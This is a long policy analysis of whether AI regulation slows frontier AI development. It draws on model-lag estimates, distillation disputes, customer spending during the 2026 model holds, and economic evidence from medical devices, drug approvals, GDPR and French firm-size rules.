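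The longer estimates are more convincing, because Kimi K3 did much worse on tests that Moonshot had not chosen. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The American models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 achieved none.

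The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. American developers block many requests for attack code, so a follower would have few examples to copy. But such blocks do not hold a follower back for long. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own by late September. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, the first model with that ability, less than six months earlier.

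### xAI and Meta: followers with plenty of chips

Elon Musk's xAI had to follow the same national rules as OpenAI and Anthropic. The company was announced in July 2023, and by July 2025 its Grok 4 scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's index, level with OpenAI's o3 (147.3), which was released 84 days earlier.

xAI caught up by using an enormous amount of computing power. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, over 100 times as many as DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI passed it 29 days later with GPT-5, which probably took about an eighth as many. Money and a quickly built data centre brought xAI level with the leaders, but it had not learned to train as efficiently as they did.

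A more recent example is Meta's Muse Spark, which was 62 days behind the frontier on Epoch AI's scores when Meta released it in April 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released 12 days later, was 153 days behind by the same measure. Meta had far more chips than Moonshot, but it had also spent heavily on hiring, so the difference can't be attributed to chips alone.

### Accusations of distillation

In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied in September, when *Nature* published its paper on R1 with the reviewers' questions. DeepSeek said R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, although its base model had been exposed to AI-written text on the web.

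In February 2026, Anthropic made a broader accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which did not immediately respond to reporters. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) by Epoch AI's estimate. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens for its own distillation of R1, so the alleged amount was easily large enough to matter.

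Outsiders can check such claims only roughly. Comparing the words and phrases that different models overuse suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's, but Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence. Epoch has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models may have learned from DeepSeek's data.

American developers have responded by making their models harder to copy. OpenAI hides its models' raw reasoning, and since September 2025 Anthropic has refused service to majority Chinese-owned companies. In November 2026 the US government also introduced measures.

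The 93-day lag Raschka measured in December is consistent with Ahmed's upper estimate of nine months for the Chinese lag, because Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4 and must have trained it before the measures could take effect. The next few Chinese releases will be a better test. If Chinese developers have kept up mainly through distillation, those releases should fall further behind, even on public benchmarks.

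### Does lighter regulation explain the catching up?

Epoch AI found that open-weight models were an average of three months behind frontier models from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months behind in early 2026, after the EU's duties and California's law had come into force. If these rules on the leaders had helped followers, the lag should have shrunk. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the fairly steady lag to a gap in computing power that has also changed little.

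Government review can't explain Kimi K3's short lag, which Raschka puts at 95 days. Moonshot planned to publish the weights on July 27, and 95 days earlier was April 23, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 was closest to models from February and March. GPT-5.5 and those models all came out before the executive order of June 2. Review might have shortened Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag if it delayed the release of Claude Fable 5.1, but no review dates are public.

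scaling01 sees a larger role for the law. He thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models in July because the legal situation for releases was uncertain, and that nobody would have talked of China catching up if they had released them. He offers no evidence of the companies' motives. Anthropic's nine-week restriction of Mythos Preview, the longest documented case, was its own decision and began before the order. Chinese companies are not free of rules either, since they must file with a regulator before they offer a chatbot to the public.

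Models from developers under the same national rules had very different results. These figures all come from Epoch AI:

| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | United States | April 2025 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 132.7 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | United States | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |
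| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 145.3 |

Grok 4 used more than 200 times as much computation as Llama 4 Maverick and scored almost 15 points higher, which is about a year of progress at the frontier. Part of the difference in scores is due to method, since Grok 4 was a reasoning model and Maverick was not. Alibaba's two models got the same score although one used three times as much computation as the other. Only the one that used less computation was a reasoning model.

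Mistral, Europe's main developer, was behind before the EU's rules applied to it. Its Medium 3 model scored 134.9 in May 2025, over four points less than the January version of DeepSeek-R1. The EU's obligations for such models began that August.

Having more chips does not guarantee that a developer will follow the frontier more closely. Amazon owns some of the world's largest data centres, and the US review framework exempts open-weight models for now, yet Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier at its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot, which has far fewer chips, was 64 days behind. Amazon may have used only part of its computing power for Ergo, or Moonshot may have copied more. The rules that apply to each company do not seem to explain the difference.

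## What happened in medicine, medical devices and privacy when rules changed?

Frontier AI has few developers and its rules are new, so it offers little evidence of how rule changes affect innovation. The best available substitute is economists' research on older industries, which they have studied for much longer. Aviation, which some people propose as a model for regulating AI, and medicine are both imperfect comparisons. A new drug or device takes years to develop and its maker cannot use it to invent the next one, whereas a frontier AI developer finishes a model every few months and can use it for research during a review.

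### The first device of a new kind waits longest

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a high-risk medical device, such as a heart valve, before a company can sell it. *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2014) compares the first device in each new category with the next company's version, using approvals from 1977 to 2007. The first device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review, which implies about 28 months compared with 21.

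The FDA first approved implantable defibrillators in 1983. From 1998, some modified versions counted as a new category and waited longer for approval, even though reviewers had known the technology for years, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that Stern blames uncertainty on both sides rather than mainly the technology. The FDA did not know how to judge the results of different kinds of study, and the company did not know which data to collect.

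The first applicant helps the regulator answer these questions, and later applicants benefit. After the FDA published guidance on nine kinds of device, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. They fell by 6.6 months for drug-releasing stents, which hold arteries open, but only 2.8 months for heart valves. Some of the drop might have happened without the guidance, since reviewers also gain experience with each application.

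The extra wait makes going first less attractive. Stern estimates that it takes up 16% to 21% of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself, which implies that the pioneer would have the market to itself for roughly three to four years. The published version of the study, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), estimates the cost of the wait at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

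Small companies seem to avoid that cost. Fierce Biotech's *Study* reports that private companies with revenue below $500 million made 14% of follow-on devices but only 7% of truly new ones. They may instead lack the money for ambitious research. But small companies make up at least a third of pioneers in the drug industry, where research is also expensive and the first drug of its kind gets through review slightly faster than its followers.

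Regulators probably need to learn how to review AI, too. Anthropic and OpenAI dealt with US officials in June 2026, before any framework existed, and later releases may have gone more smoothly as a result. Stern's findings also suggest that keeping the finished framework secret disadvantages developers that were not at the White House briefing.

AI developers have much shorter leads over their rivals than device makers do, so short delays matter more. If followers need three to eight months to match a leader, a 30-day delay equals 12% to 33% of the lead, about the same share that device pioneers lose to a seven-month delay. The actual loss could be smaller because followers copy the leader partly by using its public model, so a late launch delays them too.

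### Looser rules for older devices

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices need approval based on clinical evidence, at an average cost of $75 million. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show only that their product is similar to an existing one, which costs $24 million and takes ten months on average. For most Class I devices, registering the factory is enough. The cost figures come from a survey of 204 mostly young companies.

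Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II, and 56 that it moved from Class II to Class I, with similar types that stayed in the same class. The moves are a reasonable natural experiment because companies had trouble predicting them, and innovation had followed similar trends beforehand in the types that moved and those that stayed.

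Patents and new device submissions more than doubled after devices moved from Class III to Class II. For each type of device, a new company entered about every 17 months instead of once a decade, a 600% increase from a very low base. The move from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect. Patents rose by 62%, but this increase was not statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison. Prices of outpatient procedures using the devices fell by 32%.

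Serious injuries and deaths did not rise significantly after the first kind of move, and they fell after the second. Rogers thinks this is partly because companies whose devices moved to Class I could no longer defend themselves in court by pointing to FDA clearance. This gave large companies, which have the most to lose in a lawsuit, a stronger reason to make their devices safer.

These results apply to established devices with good safety records, because those are the ones the FDA chose for lighter regulation. Rogers warns that relaxing the rules while people are still discovering how a device can fail may increase the risk. Frontier models are at that early stage, so his study supports lighter review of last year's models more strongly than of this year's. The argument also assumes that courts will hold companies liable for harm.

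However, *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) studied newer, riskier devices, comparing the United States with the EU, which required less testing. It estimated that the American requirements were about right and that the EU would benefit from more testing. Testing delays products but also shows buyers whether they work.

Even so, testing takes up only part of the time a company spends in review. The EU has since tightened its rules, and *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports a median of 19 to 22 months from application to certificate. A substantial share of that time goes to steps before the technical assessment and to issuing the certificate afterwards. The figures come from an industry survey with self-selected respondents, and some of the figures do not add up. But an AI review could also last longer than its tests if officials are slow to start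 or to sign off.

### Faster drug reviews and their effect on safety

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act, the 1992 reform that Abiri cites, paid for more FDA reviewers and also set deadlines for the agency. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found that approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002. They attributed about two-thirds of the drop, or between six and seven months, to the law. Most of that reduction came in the first five years.

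Several researchers have asked whether the deadlines made approvals less safe. Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and his colleagues found that approvals clustered in the two months before a deadline. According to the Harvard Gazette (2008), drugs approved then were two to three times more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons than those approved in the months after the deadline. MM+M, a trade magazine, reports that 14% of the 97 drugs approved just before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 others.

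Those percentages amount to about 14 drugs in one group and six in the other, so a few more or fewer cases would change the result noticeably. The FDA disputed the finding. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reports that the agency's own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before a deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers rechecked their numbers and stood by them. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) later again linked approvals just before a deadline with more safety problems.

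The law also gave patients useful drugs sooner, so it did not necessarily harm them overall. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their "extreme upper bound" for the harm from drugs later withdrawn was 56,000 years. On those figures, the benefit was at least three times the harm. However, they converted economic gains into years of life, so the estimated benefit depends on the value they gave to a year.

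The drug law suggests that deadlines for AI reviews need enough staff to meet them. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, found that even with the new money, the law had contributed to heavier workloads, more departures and less training among FDA reviewers. The US order on frontier models sets a 30-day limit but relies on existing budgets, so AI reviewers may also have to rush.

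The consequences of running out of time also differ. The FDA can miss a deadline or reject a drug, whereas under the order a developer may release its model even if the reviewers haven't finished. If something goes wrong after release, an authority can have a hosted model taken offline, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Researchers will also struggle to measure whether deadlines make AI reviews worse. The Harvard study drew on 313 drugs. If six developers each released three models a year, it would take more than 17 years to collect as many cases, and by then the early cases would have little bearing on current models.

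### The apps that disappeared under EU privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in the EU on May 25, 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and sets fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the number of new ones by 47%.

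Some of the missing apps would probably have been popular. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total, which suggests that developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that, in the long run, consumers lose 32% of the benefit they would otherwise get from apps. The estimate leaves out any value people place on better privacy.

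In 2022, University of Oxford researchers published a rebuttal arguing that Google itself had removed many of the apps. Google announced in December 2017 that it would require developers to update outdated apps, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. Its store lost 116,654 apps in a single day more than a month before the GDPR took effect, and Apple's store had no similar drop. The rebuttal makes it hard to accept the claim that the GDPR led to the removal of a third of all apps. In a survey by Janßen and colleagues, only one in seven German developers had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, though the survey missed developers who had already given up.

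The evidence on new apps is stronger, because their number fell by about half in both stores. But there is no good control group, since the law covers any company that handles EU residents' data, wherever it is based. The decline also began before the law took effect. Developers may have been anticipating it, but Apple also started rejecting apps built from commercial templates in 2017.

Jia, Jin and Wagman found that young technology companies in the EU raised less venture capital than American ones after the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, took effect. If some investors moved their money to the United States, the comparison overstates the total loss of investment.

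Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that soon after the law took effect, websites used about 15% fewer outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics. The market also became about 17% more concentrated, because websites tended to keep the largest suppliers, especially Google. The drop in the number of suppliers had disappeared by the end of 2018. Some studies also found that the users who still agreed to share their data were worth more to companies, enough to make up for those who refused.

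Like app developers, AI researchers often cannot tell which ideas will work, so a rule that made every small experiment more expensive would stop some good ideas along with the bad ones. The compute thresholds in the frontier AI laws largely avoid this problem. The GDPR has no such threshold and applies to a small AI developer's training data as much as to Google's.

A temporary advantage for large companies may matter more in AI. Website suppliers took about seven months to recover, the same as the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones from 2023 to 2025.

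### French companies that stay below 50 employees

In France, a company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used company records to test whether the prospect of these duties discourages innovation. The share of companies that innovate falls sharply just below the threshold.

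That could have other causes, so the researchers ran a second test. Companies usually innovate more when demand grows in the countries they export to. This increase was much smaller among companies with just under 50 employees, apparently because they did not want to grow past the threshold.

Aghion and colleagues fitted an economic model to these data and estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%. That would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The gap just below the threshold is visible in the data, but the 5.7% figure depends on the model's assumptions.

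The rules reduced incremental patents but not radical innovation, because a company taking on the new duties wants an invention big enough to justify them. However, Griffith and Macartney (2014) compared countries and found that laws protecting jobs reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation.

A company close to one of the thresholds in the AI laws might also hold back, but a developer cannot stay small and remain at the frontier, and the leaders passed these thresholds long ago. The French result is more relevant to smaller developers behind the frontier, which could keep their training runs just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, especially as better methods let them do more with the same computing power.

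### Can a rule increase innovation?

Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that strict but well-designed environmental rules can make companies more innovative. For example, a factory that has to reduce its waste may find a cheaper way to use its materials. They thought such improvements could offset part of the cost of compliance, or even save more than compliance costs. This is known as the Porter hypothesis.

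Economists still disagree about how regulation affects innovation, as Daizadeh (2022) notes in *US Medical Product Regulation-Innovation*. Abiri cites a 2017 review of the evidence on environmental rules, which concluded that the rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can lead to more innovation in clean technology. This supports the modest claim that rules can steer research towards the problems they target, but it is weaker support for the claim that companies benefit overall.

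The French findings are consistent with the modest claim, because setting up a works council gives engineers no technical problem to solve. AI rules include both paperwork, such as filing disclosure statements, and demands for stronger safeguards, which give researchers something to invent.

The classifier that Anthropic trained during the June export controls is an example of the second kind. The pressure led to a new safeguard, but also to a slightly less useful product. The strong version of Porter's claim would hold in AI only if complying with a rule helped a developer build its next model sooner or more cheaply, and no such case has been well documented so far.

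## Who gains and who loses when compliance takes time?

A developer that has to wait for a reviewer may lose ground to rivals that don't. How much it loses depends on what those rivals can do in the meantime. In AI, many of them learn from the leader's products.

### A leader, a follower and a one-month delay

Suppose a follower normally matches each of the leader's models four months after release, and a review delays the leader's next release by a month. If the follower works entirely on its own, it still reaches the same level on the same date, so the leader's public lead falls to three months. In this case, a delay of *d* months always cuts the lead by *d* months.

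Most followers depend on the leader to some extent, because they train on its model's answers or study what the model can do. Let *s* be the share of a follower's progress that depends on the released model. If compliance delays the release by *d* months, that part of the follower's work is delayed too, which sets the follower back by *s* × *d* months and shrinks the lead by only (1 − *s*) × *d*. If *s* is one half, a one-month delay cuts a four-month lead to 3.5 months.

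| Share of the follower's progress that needs the leader's model | Lead after a one-month delay | Lead after a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 1 month |
| One quarter | 3.25 months | 1.75 months |
| One half | 3.5 months | 2.5 months |
| Three quarters | 3.75 months | 3.25 months |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured *s*. It is probably small when only one leader has to wait, since followers can learn from another leader's model. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were unavailable to the general public at the same time for only five days, from June 26 to July 1, 2026. If *s* were one half, the 13-day hold on GPT-5.6 would have shortened OpenAI's public lead by six and a half days.

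Leading developers are also trying to make *s* smaller. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5 curbs* that Anthropic built limits into Fable 5 to keep Chinese AI companies out, but the strongest complaints came from Western researchers, and the company soon made some concessions. If such limits work, followers will take longer to catch up, but the leader will lose more of its public lead with each month of delay.

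The calculation treats the leader's public lead as its whole lead, which is wrong if the leader's researchers keep using the new model during the hold. In the example, they advance by a full month while the follower advances by half a month. If the leader was also four months ahead in internal development at the start, that lead grows to 4.5 months while its public lead falls to 3.5. The public lead does not shrink further if later releases are also held for a month.

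By contrast, a review that stops the leader's work takes half a month off its real lead each time, so a four-month lead is gone after eight reviews.

### What customers did while the models were held

The government holds of June and July 2026 are a small test of whether customers leave when a model becomes unavailable. Most of the available data comes from companies that issue business payment cards and covers mainly American customers.

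Anthropic does not seem to have lost many customers. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that 34.4% of businesses using Ramp, an expense management company, paid Anthropic in April, compared with 32.3% for OpenAI. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* puts Anthropic's share at 43.5% in July, up 1.1 points in a month, which implies 42.4% in June. That is eight points higher than in April, although much of the rise may have come in May, before the suspension. The figures also count every business that pays anything, so they would miss a customer that kept its subscription but spent less.

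Some spending probably moved. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, based on another card company's transactions, found that Anthropic retook the lead from OpenAI in July. OpenAI was therefore ahead in June, when Fable 5 was offline for more than half the month. The two companies together took about 98% of AI spending in both months, so if customers left Anthropic because of the suspension, most of their money apparently went to its closest American rival. But one card company's data can't establish the cause. Businesses that run open-weight models on rented servers also pay a cloud provider, so Slash may not count that spending.

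The press report *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* says that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the limits on Fable, and has since rebounded. Ramp's ranking of spending on Anthropic's models in July, which Willison reproduces, gives a rough bound on the size of the slowdown. Fable 5 had returned by then, but Opus 4.8 received more than three times as much spending as Fable 5, and Sonnet 4.6 received at least as much as Fable 5, so Fable accounted for at most about 19% of the total.

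Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, or $127 million a day. If Fable would have brought in 19% of this, 19 days without it cost Anthropic about $450 million, or 4% of second-quarter revenue. The real loss was probably much lower, because customers could switch to Opus 4.8. But Fable might have sold better in July if the government had never interrupted it.

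OpenAI's loss was probably of a similar size. Its annualised revenue rose 35% during the third quarter to more than $40 billion, with much of the increase due to GPT-5.6, according to the press report. If the new model caused the whole increase, which is a high estimate, each day of delay cost about $28 million and 13 days cost about $370 million. That is less than 1% of a year's revenue at the new rate, and the loss would be smaller if some customers bought later instead.

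Conditions that remain after a hold may matter more than the hold. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to weaker models, OpenAI's impressive Astra, the season, and Fable's data retention requirements. According to the press report, the Trump administration imposed data retention rules. A business that can't accept such rules will avoid the model for as long as they last, which could be much longer than 19 days.

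Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar restrictions could return, and that they could also damage its reputation and put off customers, partners and employees, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence that customers have left.

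### Did customers turn to Chinese open-weight models?

Chinese developers tried to take advantage. Zhipu AI launched GLM-5.2 one day after Fable 5 went offline, and its founder called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" and pointed out that anyone could download his model. Shen (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that Zhipu's shares rallied and that businesses around the world began to reconsider their dependence on American technology.

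Models that run on a company's own servers are attractive because no foreign government can switch them off. *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？* (李, 2026) lists other reasons: companies can adapt the model to their own data, avoid depending on a single supplier, and save money by giving routine work to cheaper models. That June, models from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and MiniMax were among the most used on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different models.

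Much of this interest predates the suspension. Yash Patel, head of the AI company Applied Compute, told reporters he had heard more from customers about owning their models in the past month than in the whole year before. He said this within a week of the suspension, so most of that month had passed before Fable 5 went offline. Patel connects the trend to rising prices and the shift to usage-based billing. Ramp also reported growing use of cheaper models in July and again in August, when Fable 5 was back. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* shows that Anthropic still gained customers in August, with a share of 43.8%.

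By autumn, Chinese companies had become the global default for open-weight models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026). The suspension probably strengthened a trend that price had already started. The suspension's effect may have been larger abroad, because the directive targeted foreign users, but the card data would not show this. Weekly usage figures by country, from before and after June 12, would be better evidence.

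### Fixed costs and who is exempt

Compliance usually favours large companies, because much of its cost is fixed. A risk report takes roughly as long to write whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million. If a law costs every developer $5 million a year, that is 0.025% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, 1% for one that earns $500 million, and 50% for one that earns $10 million.

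The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American financial rules after the 2008 crisis, is a cautionary example. It targeted risk-taking on Wall Street, but Abiri, who generally favours regulation, cites estimates that it raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and that 90% of small banks had higher compliance costs. Many small banks stopped offering certain mortgages or lines of credit.

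Waiting is also harder for a small company. Anthropic went on selling Opus 4.8 while Fable 5 was offline, but a start-up with only one model would have had nothing to sell and still had to pay its staff.

Lawmakers have tried to spare small developers by using thresholds. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that a compute threshold covers only companies that can afford scrutiny, because they can already pay for a frontier training run. The laws of California, New York and Illinois go further and reserve most duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Small developers may therefore gain from these laws, because compliance takes up their larger rivals' time but not theirs.

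The protection has gaps. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations has no revenue test, so a start-up that spends investors' money on one large training run takes on the full set of duties before earning anything. Computing also gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more companies every year unless lawmakers raise it, which Belfield expected them to do. Under the American pre-release framework, a small company with a sufficiently capable closed model could face the same 30-day review as Google, with far fewer people to answer the reviewers' questions.

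Like the French threshold of 50 employees, a revenue threshold can discourage companies just below it from growing. Under the $5 million assumption, a company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million would take in $2 million more but spend $5 million more. It might therefore delay a sale or an acquisition by a few months.

### Do the leaders want rules that burden their rivals?

Critics often accuse the leading AI companies of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to serve the industry's interests. The charge holds only if the companies are asking for rules, those rules would burden their rivals more than them, the companies stand to profit, and profit is why they are asking.

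AI companies do ask for limits, but not consistently. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that the leading developers must improve their models more slowly, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman quickly voiced support. In March 2025, the industry was asking for fewer rules. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning that state laws could weaken American competitiveness, Google's request that federal law override state rules on frontier models, and Anthropic's call to remove barriers to rapid deployment. If the companies have long planned to use regulation against competitors, they have not stuck to that plan.

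The three state laws that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares put most of their duties on the leading developers, and none of them stops a smaller rival from releasing a model. They therefore don't fit well with the charge that regulation protects the leaders from competition.

Limits on open-weight models would affect companies differently. In July, Nvidia organised an open letter against such limits, and OpenAI and Google signed a few days late. Anthropic had not signed by July 29, when Masnick (2026) wrote about the letter. The company says it opposes a ban, but Masnick argues that it wants to prohibit everything that makes open-weight models useful. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, so it would lose nothing directly if they were restricted.

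There is also a safety reason for treating open-weight models differently. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often easily remove the models' safeguards. He wants the United States to build safer open-weight models of its own, which would address the danger without protecting Anthropic from competition.

The leading AI companies would probably profit from restrictions. Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that they are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models reduce their commercial advantage. Ramp's figures support the point about competition, and its analysts see the spread of cheaper models as a threat to companies that rely on selling expensive ones.

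Motive is much harder to prove. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, concludes that the executives want to keep their market dominance, since their companies are still buying more computing power and preparing new models. The newspaper has an interest too, because Chinese developers would lose the most from American limits on open-weight models. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down alone and wants the whole industry to slow down together. A company trying to hold back its rivals would take this position, but so would one that sincerely feared a race and saw no benefit in dropping out of it.

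A sacrifice that a company makes when its rivals don't is better evidence. Anthropic announced a six-week postponement of pretraining about a month after the prospectus became public. This may be such a sacrifice, though outsiders can't tell how large it is.

Washington has not favoured Anthropic either. In February, four months before the export controls, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told investors its views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) says the filing also lists tighter Western regulation as a threat, because competitors in less regulated regions could grow faster.

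The evidence suggests that the leaders have a conflict of interest over open-weight models, but it does not show that they issue their warnings mainly for commercial advantage. A rule can protect both the public and its sponsor's profits. Lawmakers can reduce the danger of regulatory capture by asking whether they would still want the rule if a company with nothing to gain had proposed it.

### Does review hand the lead to China?

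Many opponents of regulation argue that China gains a month for every month an American developer spends on compliance. Steven Koonin, a former US energy official now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, makes a careful version of this argument in *Regulating AI Development* (2026). He accepts rules on how people use AI, for example in hiring or medicine, but objects to rules meant to restrain the development of more capable models.

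Koonin thinks such rules are nearly impossible to enforce worldwide. Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, but a data centre training an AI model looks much like one forecasting the weather, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds. He also expects governments to break an agreement once it becomes expensive, as many have done with their climate targets. Democracies would comply openly, while authoritarian states could cheat in secret. Voters would not give up better diagnoses and faster drug discovery for long. He concludes that slowing only Western developers would be "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution".

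Koonin still supports oversight, though he opposes requiring approval before release. He wants frontier developers to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, tests and incidents, and to let a government body inspect those records in confidence. Like bank examiners, its officials could require a company to fix problems early.

Abiri rejects the belief, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that it rests on three false assumptions: that a lead gained through speed will last, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that being first improves security more than rushing harms it. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025, although the United States had about ten times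 as much AI computing capacity. Abiri writes that countries are accepting "permanent risks for temporary benefits" if rivals get the same dangerous capabilities months later anyway.

His figures stop just after the release of DeepSeek-R1, when the gap was unusually small. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average through 2025, and some recent estimates are as high as nine. A short lead also weakens part of his case, because each month of review uses up a larger share of the lead.

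Koonin's point about enforcement is right for small models but weaker at the frontier. His example of a model that could be trained undetected has 70 billion parameters, whereas Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Belfield argues the opposite, that frontier training needs huge, visible sites and chips from a very concentrated supply chain. Many steps in making those chips involve only one to three companies, while each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has six to 59 manufacturers. Satellite images can reveal the size of such sites, as they did for Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, but they can't show what the chips are computing. Belfield concedes that his scheme would matter much less if better methods allowed frontier training on far fewer chips.

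Koonin's charge of abdication applies to rules that slow development. But the holds of June 2026 mainly delayed customers, so they probably did little to help China catch up in development. The American measures of November against chip smuggling and distillation may add three to six months to China's lag. Access to computing power and to American models' outputs seems to affect the lead much more than the reviews held so far.

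China also regulates AI, but experts disagree about how much its rules slow Chinese companies. Beijing dropped a broad licensing requirement from the draft of its 2023 measures. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor whom Abiri cites, argues that this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another scholar he cites, calls the same rules "quite heavy-handed". The rules probably delay the release of a chatbot in China more than they delay Chinese companies' efforts to compete abroad. Pressure on these companies may be growing, though. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

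Some supporters of review think it could help American companies by making customers trust their products. Abiri's best evidence comes from British finance, where the regulator lets companies test new products under its supervision. Companies in the programme raised 15% more funding and were 50% more likely to raise capital. This suggests supervision can reassure investors, but the regulator chose the participants. AI customers may also care about other things. In 2026, price and control drew many businesses to Chinese models, and the sudden loss of Fable 5 made American models look less dependable. Review is more likely to expand the market if customers also know that an approved model will stay available.

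Koonin and Abiri disagree most about what a lead of a few months is worth. China's GLM-5.3 could build complete software exploits less than six months after Claude Mythos Preview. In between, selected organisations could use Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. This supports Koonin's view that it matters who develops a capability first, even if the lead is as short as Abiri expects. But the defenders had that time partly because Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, so the delayed release helped make the lead useful.

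## Would the rules now proposed slow development, and are they meant to?

Most of the AI rules under discussion in the United States in December 2026 would delay releases more than development. Two proposals could slow development itself: the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, and California's SB 27. Supporters of SB 27 hope it will slow development.

| Proposal | How it would work | What it could delay |
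|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators test models inside companies; the Commerce Secretary can block a release | Release and development |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations test models; no release without approval | Mainly release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations test models; the government can block dangerous ones | Mainly release |
| California SB 27 | Limits on research computing and on using new models for research | Development |
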